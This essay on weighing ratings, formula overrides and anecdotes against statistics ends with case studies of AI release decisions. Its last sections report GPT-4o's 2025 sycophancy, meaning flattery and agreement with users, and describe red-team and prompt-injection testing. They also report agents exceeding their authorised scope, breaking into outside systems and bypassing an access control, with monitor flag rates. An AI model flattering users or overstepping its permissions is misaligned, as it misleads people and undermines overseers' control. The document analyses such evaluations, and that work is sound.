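Ratings also remove some ambiguity. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that used the word "strong" in reports on companies' founders. Members could read it as praise or doubt, depending on what they already thought. The firm now compares each founder with dozens of others it has met and records a percentile.

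*Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a short summary of the method, adds that raters should start from a base rate whenever they can. A percentile cannot replace the base rate. Most new companies fail, so a founder in the top tenth of those the firm has met may still be likely to fail.

The best evidence for the method comes from the Israeli Army. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits, which had predicted poorly, with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. The simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance better than the old overall ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

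Nobody has comparable evidence for boardrooms. Members of the venture capital firm told Kahneman and colleagues that the protocol saved time and improved several investment decisions, but people who adopt a procedure are likely to remember its successes. Kahneman and colleagues say that the quantitative effects will take years to assess.

The protocol also ends with a holistic vote. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because intuition can account for how the qualities interact. The first reason has no bearing on accuracy. Without fixed weights, a board can still count the same rating heavily for one company and lightly for the next. Such inconsistency is much of the reason experts are less accurate than formulas.

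A board could instead treat its delayed impression as one more rating in a formula. Suppose the average rating correlates 0.40 with the outcome and the impression correlates 0.30. If the two correlate 0.5 with each other, weighting them equally raises the correlation with the outcome slightly, to 0.404. If they correlate 0.8, because the impression mostly repeats the ratings, equal weights lower it to 0.37. The impression improves the prediction only if it adds information the ratings lack, and it then needs a suitably small weight.

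### Three candidates for one job

In this invented example, a hospital panel is choosing a ward manager from three candidates. The panel converts their scores on a knowledge test to a scale from 1 to 5. It then asks each candidate how they handled an emergency, a staffing rota and a dispute between colleagues.

Petra describes evacuating a ward at night during a power cut, and the panel is gripped. Her answers about the rota and the dispute are vague, but because the panel has just heard the evacuation story, it takes the vagueness for modesty. Owen gives careful, rather dull answers. Ruth has the best test score and says little. The panel chooses Petra based on its overall impression.

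Suppose the panel had instead scored each answer against a written description of a good one, before discussing anybody as a whole.

| Candidate | Emergency | Rota | Dispute | Test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Owen | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Ruth | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.25 |

With equal weights, Owen gets the job. If the panel had ignored the interviews and used the test alone, it would have chosen Ruth.

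Petra's story still counts in her favour, since she gets full marks for it. But for her to come first, the emergency question would need more than half of the total weight, with the rest shared equally. That weighting might be right for someone who will run an emergency department. The panel could have chosen it beforehand, so that all three candidates faced the same standard.

Equal weights are also a choice, and Ruth overtakes Owen if the test counts for more than 57% and the three answers share the rest. In research on hiring, structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance and tests of mental ability 0.31. This suggests giving the test less than 57%, though a knowledge test might predict performance better than a test of mental ability. The example shows how the procedure can change who is chosen, but only the candidates' later work would show whether Owen was the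 right choice.

### Recorded exceptions to a formula

An organisation can also make decisions by formula and allow people to overrule the formula only when they record a broken-leg cue. They should write down the fact, why the formula does not already account for it, and what they expect to happen, because without that prediction nobody can check the exception later.

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 70% of the time. Overriding it corrects its errors but also reverses its correct predictions, so overrides improve accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. The odds that it is wrong in an ordinary case are 3 to 7, so a fact that justifies an override must be more than about 2.3 times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct predictions. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the fact must be more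 than nine times as common among its errors.

Criminal justice agencies have used something close to this rule. Federal probation officers in the United States use a risk tool to classify people under supervision, but may override it for listed reasons, such as when someone is a sex offender, is persistently violent or has mental health problems. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) is one of several studies that suggest overrides make risk tools less accurate. Clinicians who assess young offenders may also override a risk category in exceptional cases. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier research, including Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), also found that overrides reduced accuracy.

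These results are strong evidence against broad permission to override, but weaker evidence against a strict broken-leg rule. Such a rule allows overrides only for rare surprises, and a conviction for a sexual offence is not one, because the designers of a risk tool could include it as a variable and estimate its weight from the data. Officers may also be guarding against rare but terrible offences, and that caution will count as error in any study that treats all reoffending equally.

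Hiring data allow a more direct comparison. Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms where managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group on a test. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that relying on the test raised the average time workers stayed by about 15%. Managers sometimes hired a middle-scoring applicant while top scorers were available, and later hired those top scorers for other openings. According to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, these top scorers stayed about 8% longer than the people chosen ahead of them.

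The typical worker in these jobs stayed about three months, so 8% is roughly a week. Part of that week may be due to the wait itself, because applicants who are still available weeks later may have fewer alternatives and so be less likely to leave.

Other evidence on overrides is mostly unfavourable. In Angelova and colleagues' study of bail decisions, most judges' overrides were no better than random. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review, concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where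 merchants' changes to demand forecasts did harm on average, and other research in which the effect of such changes varied by company.

The main counterexample comes from a child protection hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workers there were less likely to follow faulty scores, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. But a score that is wrong because of a computer fault is easier to spot than a correctly calculated score that doesn't fit a particular family.

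A record of exceptions takes a long time to become informative. If the break-even point is 50%, a manager who gets 12 of 20 overrides right has a record that coin flips would match or beat about one time in four. If she gets 120 of 200 right, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Real broken legs are rare, so someone who uses the rule properly may never make 200 overrides, and the organisation will have to judge the rule by pooling everyone's overrides. It also won't know how some overrides turned out, such as those that rejected applicants the formula favoured.

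Another option is to include the person's knowledge in the formula. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes research on predicting how long operations will take. The researchers suggest asking the expert how far her private information should move the prediction, and entering that adjustment as a variable. The formula can then use her adjustments, with a weight estimated from the data, without letting her decide the final prediction.

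### Warnings and instructions

Telling people to be careful is easier than changing the procedure. James Wainberg and his colleagues tested that instruction on accounting decisions in which anecdotes conflicted with better statistics.

The American regulator that inspects audit firms publishes detailed descriptions of the faults it finds. For small firms, it also states how many audits it inspected. Readers need both to compare firms. If inspectors found faults in 6 of 60 audits at one firm and 4 of 10 at another, the first firm's report would describe more faulty audits, but its fault rate would be much lower, at 10% against 40%.

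In *The impact of anecdotal data in regulatory audit firm inspection reports*, Wainberg, Kida and colleagues (2013) asked managers and other business professionals to evaluate two audit firms as if they sat on a company's audit committee. The researchers varied both the number of faults described and the number of audits inspected. Participants responded to the number of faults and gave too little weight to the number of inspections. Wainberg's dissertation, *An Investigation into PCAOB Reporting Deficiencies* (2010), had already concluded that simply printing the number of inspections in the report was ineffective.

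*Stories vs Statistics* (Wainberg, 2018) describes an experiment in which managers made a similar mistake. They had substantial business experience and were given both an anecdote and statistics to help them choose how to invest capital. Despite their experience, they relied too much on the anecdote and made worse choices as a result.

The researchers tried two remedies, prompting participants to take a scientific outlook and encouraging them to argue against the anecdote. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, which summarises an early version of the work, reports that both reduced the anecdote's influence in an auditing task and a management task. The 2018 paper also reports an improvement from the scientific outlook.

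Wainberg and his colleagues claim only that the remedies reduced the bias, so it is less clear how much remained. Similarly, in an experiment on a medical treatment, adding rows of small icons to show how many patients had improved made people think better of the treatment, but one patient's bad experience still lowered their opinion of it.

Stories can sway people who know they are unrepresentative. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still changed their beliefs. People who saw stories about the wrong company made the same kind of error even after being clearly told to disregard them.

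Arguing against an anecdote may work better than a general warning because it gives the reader a specific task. She has to ask how easily such a story could arise if its conclusion were false, and people tend to forget this half of the likelihood ratio. This explanation fits experiments on a different bias, in which researchers used more than 20,000 participants to test thirty ways of stopping attractive applicants from getting an advantage in a made-up admissions task. Only four reduced the discrimination, and the most effective ones mostly gave people concrete strategies for attending to the relevant criteria.

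These remedies can also do harm. In Wainberg's experiments the statistics were better evidence than the anecdote and contradicted it, so anything that reduced the anecdote's influence improved the decision. But a hospital board that ignored an informative account from a patient because of such a warning would judge less accurately. An instruction to consider both sides of the ratio is safer than one that only encourages doubt.

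### Pooling separate estimates

A board can get a likelihood ratio for a patient's account from each of its members. Each member privately estimates how many patients would say something similar if the board interviewed one at each of 100 unsafe units, and how many would at 100 safe units. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives that member's ratio. The chair then pools the ratios and applies the result to a shared base rate.

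Suppose five members give ratios of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The chair should average them, because the board has one account and five opinions about its strength. Multiplying them would treat the opinions as independent complaints from five different patients, giving a ratio of 720 and a probability of almost 99% that the unit is unsafe.

The ordinary average of the five ratios is 6.1, but most of that comes from the member who said 20. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the ratios multiplied together, is 3.7. With this method, "four times as likely" and "a quarter as likely" cancel out. With prior odds of 1 to 9, a ratio of 3.7 gives a 29% probability that the unit is unsafe. The median ratio, 3, gives 25%.

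Asking for ratios also separates disagreement about the patient's account from disagreement about the base rate. If members state only a final probability, one may say 60% because she finds the patient convincing and another because he thinks half of all surgical units are unsafe. More discussion of the patient would not help the second member, who needs to see the hospital's figures.

The benefit of pooling depends on how far members make different mistakes. If each member's error has a typical size of σ, and any two members' errors correlate at ρ, the average of *n* members has a typical error of

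$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the estimates of five members whose errors are unrelated reduces the typical error by 55%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces it by 23%, and averaging fifty reduces it by only 29%. Collecting estimates before discussion helps limit this correlation, because once a respected surgeon has called the account devastating, her colleagues will tend to err in the same direction as she does.

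If members of a group don't talk to each other, they may miss something that only one of them knows. A member who gives an extreme estimate about a hospital ward, for example, may have worked there. A sensible order is to share facts first, without opinions, then collect estimates privately, ask for the reasons behind the extreme ones, and collect the estimates again. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, is similar. Experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

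The cases already described support pooling only indirectly, because the people in them did not estimate likelihood ratios. Four doctors reading the same comments ranked residents far more reliably than one did, and many bidders together set fairly accurate interest rates on Prosper. People who are poor at judging how much a story should count may also be poor at estimating its likelihood ratio. But if they write down a ratio of 20, others can at least see it and ask for the reason.

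Someone who has to decide alone can make the same judgement on two occasions and average the results. When professional raters marked the same essays twice, averaging each rater's two marks improved accuracy. This helps less than averaging marks from different raters, because a rater's second mark repeats many, though not all, of the errors in the first.

### Details that ratings leave out

A natural objection to scoring accounts is that a rating discards whatever made the account worth hearing. For example, "Dispute: 2" does not record what Petra said.

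Rounding causes very little of the loss. If the quality of interview answers follows a bell curve, and the panel sorts them into five equal groups scored 1 to 5, the scores correlate 0.94 with the quality the panel perceived. If that perceived quality correlates 0.40 with performance, the scores correlate about 0.38 with it. Holistic judgement usually loses more than that by weighting evidence inconsistently.

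The larger loss comes from facts that no question covers. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in a trial of college advising at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisers, using software that flagged students at risk, held 5,269 meetings. They recorded what they did from a list of 20 kinds of intervention and also wrote 1,888 free-form comments.

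The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers knew nothing more than the algorithm could, and their help had no effect, students who received an intervention should later have done about as well as similar students who did not. Later grades or persistence at college differed between the two groups for five kinds of intervention, which made up about two thirds of everything the advisers did. Judging by the comments, the advisers also seem to have known about things such as students' money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

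The two-thirds figure is an upper estimate of how often such knowledge guided the advisers. An effective intervention would pass this test even if advisers assigned it at random, and Schechtman and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. With many kinds of intervention to test, one or two could also pass by chance. Students in the advising programme graduated 7% more often than those with ordinary advisers, but Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions to show a significant benefit.

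The objection is still partly right, but how much it matters depends on the decision. A panel choosing between three candidates only needs to rank them, and ratings keep most of the information needed for that. An adviser, however, has to decide how to help a student. A risk score might correctly show that two students are equally likely to drop out, when one cannot pay her fees and the other has chosen the wrong degree. An adviser who had only the score would not know how to help either of them.

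A panel that scores an account can still keep the account itself. It can use the ratings to choose, then reread its notes on Owen's answers when planning his first months in the job. It can also test whether the ratings miss something important, as the Israeli Army's results allowed, by recording a delayed overall impression and checking later whether it predicts performance among people with the same ratings. If it does, the panel may find in its notes which fact the interviewers were responding to, and can add a question about it for the next round.

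## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against favourable metrics

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the AI model that ChatGPT used by default. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but the company relied on its favourable metrics and released the update.

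OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company decided to launch the update. A single decision has no correlation or hit rate, so the only checks on its accuracy are what happened after the launch and OpenAI's verdict that launching was "the wrong call".

### What the reviewers had

OpenAI's reviewers had four kinds of evidence about the update.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
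|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to tests with users |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
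| Hands-on checks | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaved | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The hands-on checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", are the only narrative evidence of the four. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager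 to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

### Why the numbers missed the fault

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A sycophantic model can solve equations as well as a frank one, so a good maths score has a likelihood ratio of about one for sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that the review produced hundreds of signals, but more scores of this kind don't help, because likelihood ratios of one multiply to one.

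The A/B tests may have been worse than uninformative, because people often like flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that these win their A/B tests 75% of the time while sound updates win 50% of the time. A win then raises the chance that an update is seriously sycophantic from 10% to 14%. Choosing the most popular of several candidates adds to the problem, since flattering users improves a candidate's chance of coming first.

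OpenAI had also trained the update on the kind of approval that the A/B tests measured. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The good ratings that users then gave the model were partly a result of training it to get them.

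Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT's ratings come from users who do both. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Somebody who asked in earnest might have given that answer a thumbs-up and regretted it a year later.

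Most sycophancy may still not come from user approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before the models were trained on preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

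These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI was explaining why one version was more sycophantic than the version before it, and the open models were not trained on ChatGPT users' ratings. Whatever caused the sycophancy, an A/B test of approval could not reliably have revealed it.

### How much a vague impression is worth

OpenAI's testers were right this time, but that alone does not show that OpenAI should have trusted them. How much weight their impression deserved also depends on how often they feel that a good update is off.

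Suppose, as another invented example, that 10% of updates have a serious fault and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of those.

| Sound updates that also feel off | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a serious fault after testers feel uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

The April launch is a single faulty update, so we cannot tell from it which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI's account gives no figures for earlier updates that felt off but turned out well, and there may have been many. Lambert writes that models which feel weird are common, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that relying on such judgements feels risky. Testers who are used to one version may also find almost any change of personality strange at first.

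It is also unclear how vague the testers' concern was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These statements could both be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal testing. If the employees are right, the warning was much better evidence than a vague feeling, because people are less likely to name a specific fault in a model that doesn't have it. However, the employees were speaking months later, when the fault was widely known.

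Even a weak warning can justify a delay if a bad launch is harmful enough. If launching a faulty update does five times as much damage as delaying a sound one, OpenAI should delay whenever the chance of a fault is above one in six. The chance is above that threshold in the middle row of the table but not in the bottom row.

OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It could also have asked the testers for examples of what felt off, and then measured how often the model did those things. The testers' impression would then have been useful without anyone having to decide how much weight it deserved on its own. Medical training committees use written comments in a similar way, to decide which trainees need a closer look. Measurement would have been practical, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation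 in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public sets of test questions.

The evidence that the launch was a mistake is also partly narrative. Complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the examples that spread were the most absurd or alarming ones. According to Georgetown Law's sources, users said ChatGPT had praised someone for stopping their medication. Such stories show that the fault existed and could be dangerous, but not how often it occurred. Lambert wonders whether the update was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. But OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy in its models, so the update was faulty by the company's own standard even if most users liked it.

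### Outside readings of the episode

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

Lambert is more sympathetic. He thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to believe they cover everything. He is impressed that such failures don't happen more often, given how incomplete the information is. He also reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees and calls the sycophancy a training and evaluation error.

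To explain the error, Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos's reason is that the data usually measure the wrong thing. That fits April 2025 well but is a poor general rule. In hiring, people who overruled test scores usually predicted less accurately. Those scores measured something closely related to the outcome, while OpenAI's metrics did not measure sycophancy. Whether to believe the data or the anecdotes depends on whether the data could have shown the problem the anecdotes describe.

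Georgetown Law is harsher, saying that OpenAI went ahead despite recognised problems. Its brief links the failure to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to reports that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The brief does not show that either caused this oversight, since a larger safety staff might also have had no test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law also asks who approved the launch and what the company's internal reports on sycophancy contained. OpenAI's account does not answer either question.

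Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more emphasis on business. In their account, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success at OpenAI by April 2025. If so, OpenAI wanted the A/B result for its own sake as well as for evidence about quality, and this would have made the testers' doubts harder to act on.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give hands-on checks more weight in final decisions, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and improve its other evaluations. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and would announce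 even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The version OpenAI went back to was also flawed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the update from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So even while correcting its mistake, the company accepted a known fault in behaviour to keep better scores. We don't know whether testers had felt uneasy about GG. If they had not, they missed a similar fault a month earlier.

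OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest to check, and the company kept it for its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, compares the standard version of GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

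These A/B tests improved on those of April because OpenAI used them to check for sycophancy as well as user satisfaction. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card does not state whether the tests used the same scoring method. If they did, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the method detects while still flattering people in ways it misses. Georgetown Law reports that experts had already warned of more skilful sycophancy that would be harder to detect.

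Later documents put more emphasis on related harms. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Such tests appear again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the default models it introduced that August. OpenAI published a card with each of these updates, whereas it had not announced the April 2025 update in advance. But the August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the improvement lasted.

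That card also has no section on what hands-on testers thought. OpenAI has made some tests of behaviour a condition of going further. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that, by September 2026, could block even internal use of its most capable model. But those are formal evaluations, and the central promise of 2025 was that a qualitative warning could stop a launch when the metrics looked good. None of this shows that one ever has.

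The commercial pressure also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the older model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to their report, he also linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

The August 2026 release shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence, although both kinds of evidence were quantitative. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages broke OpenAI's safety rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its tests with real users. It launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

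This case differs from April 2025 because the tests with users looked for harmful responses directly. The simulated conversations were also much harder than ordinary ones, so a rise in harmful responses there does not necessarily mean a noticeable rise in everyday use. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so a test on ordinary traffic can easily include too few to reveal a change. The card does not give the number of conversations in the online tests, which readers would need to judge how reassuring the result was.

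## Release reviews of frontier AI models: red-team reports beside benchmarks

In a release review, developers consider red-team reports alongside benchmark scores to decide whether to make a model available and with what restrictions. A red team deliberately tries to make a model fail or cause harm and records what happened, so it usually has something definite to report, whereas OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling that GPT-4o was off.

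When a red team gets a model to do something it should refuse, its report shows that the failure is possible, whatever the model's benchmark scores. A benchmark measures how often the model fails on a fixed set of tasks. Reviewers mostly want to know how often it will fail in real use. They have to infer this, because the public will ask different questions from those in the benchmark and few people will search for failures as hard as a red team does.

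### One failure in 3,000 attempts

Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers want to know whether a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Experience with similar models suggests a 10% chance of the higher rate. The red team made 3,000 attempts and got at least one failure. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and *n* attempts, the likelihood ratio of that finding is

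$$\frac{1-(1-p_1)^n}{1-(1-p_2)^n}=\frac{0.950}{0.0296}\approx 32$$

On its own, the finding raises the chance of the higher rate from 10% to 78%.

The model also got through a benchmark of 500 prompts without failing. A model with the higher failure rate would do that 61% of the time, and one with the lower rate 99.5% of the time, so the clean score has a ratio of about 0.61. On its own it lowers the chance from 10% to 6%. Using both pieces of evidence, the odds are

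$$\frac{1}{9}\times 32.15\times 0.609\approx 2.18$$

or a probability of about 69%. The clean benchmark counts for little because 500 prompts are too few to expose a failure that happens once in a thousand.

How much the red team's finding is worth depends on how hard the team searched.

| Red-team attempts | Ratio if at least one failed | Chance of the higher rate, from 10% | Ratio if none failed |
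|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | 32 | 78% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 15% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 10% | almost 0 |

After a million attempts, at least one failure is nearly certain at either rate, so learning that testers found one doesn't help show which rate is the true one. The transcript of the failure might look the same in all four rows.

Reviewers learn much more from an exact count of failures than from "at least one". Exactly one failure in 3,000 attempts has a likelihood ratio of only about 5, while exactly two have a ratio of about 510. Given the clean benchmark and exactly one failure, the chance of the higher rate is 26%, compared with 69% if reviewers know only that there was at least one. After a million attempts, they would expect about 1,000 failures at the higher rate and 10 at the lower, so the count would settle which rate is correct.

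These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of failing, regardless of how the others turned out, and that the benchmark and red-team results are independent for a given failure rate. The first assumption is often false for real prompts. If the 500 prompts were ten scenarios, each worded fifty ways, and all the wordings of a scenario passed or failed together, the clean score would have a ratio of 0.99 and reviewers would learn almost nothing from it.

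### Testers who learn from each attempt

Red teams see what nearly worked and try again, so their prompts are not a random sample. Suppose this makes each attempt twenty times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary conversation, whichever rate is true. The ratio for at least one failure in 3,000 attempts then drops from 32 to 2.2, and the final probability falls from 69% to 13%. Nobody knows the right multiplier for a real red team, so one success by skilled attackers is weak evidence about ordinary users. It is much better evidence about other skilled attackers, because they will also adapt.

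Comparing attack success rates is hard for the same reason. OpenAI reports two tests of how well GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan, a company that develops such attacks, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance fell from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 8.5% for Astra, only a threefold improvement.

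The number of attempts explains some of the difference. An attack that works 0.21% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 3% of the time, still well short of 8.5%. The attacks were also different. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it internally, so the internal test may have been closer to the attacks Astra was trained against.

A model's score also depends on where the attacks came from. OpenAI took prompts for another test from automated attackers instructed to defeat its GPT models, and it notes that lower scores for earlier models are therefore expected. Suppose two models each fail on a different 10% of prompts. A test made entirely of the first model's failures would give that model zero and the second about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had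 not used in training.

### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Some reviews assess what a model can do, and for this a single demonstration may be better evidence than a score. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

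On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability for Astra, citing both test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

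The experts' results could show that Astra finds new flaws, because one success is enough to prove that it can. Even without contamination, a perfect score on known flaws could not have shown this. But the definition requires success against many systems, and OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, so generalising from those to "many" took judgement. OpenAI says it reached its conclusion from the benchmarks and expert assessments "all together" and gives no weights, though the weights hardly mattered here because all the evidence supported the same conclusion.

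### Whether Astra stays within its limits

The evidence was less consistent on whether Astra would use these abilities without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added a separate system as bait, which held an answer but was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a serious attack on the bait in 55% of runs, while Astra never did.

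The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation. Astra faced a difficult cyber task on which earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra took harmful actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Other AI models simulated the responses, so no real system was at risk.

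Astra's failure rate was zero in one set of scenarios, 0.4% in another and 12% in a third. Each figure is correct for its set, but an average across all the scenarios would depend on how many of each kind the testers happened to write.

AISI also describes how Astra behaved during the runs, which the rates don't show. In a subset of runs likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of its task in its written reasoning, and often exceeded them anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated messages. Overlooking the rules therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, though a clearer rule made them about thirty times rarer.

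OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary for the launch, says that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. It does not mention AISI's findings, which are in the much longer system card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI's most useful evidence for estimating how often the models seriously misbehave is a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (about one in 1,600) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (about one in 740). A benchmark of 500 such tasks could easily have missed this difference, because at those rates Astra would have no flagged attempts 73% of the time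 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have none 51% of the time.

OpenAI also describes four of Astra's flagged cases. In one, a user wanted some fake accounts for testing, and Astra bypassed an access control to create them. The descriptions don't show how often such cases occur, but they help a reviewer interpret the flags. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and these four cases fit that explanation better than deliberate sabotage. However, OpenAI chose the cases, so they may not be typical.

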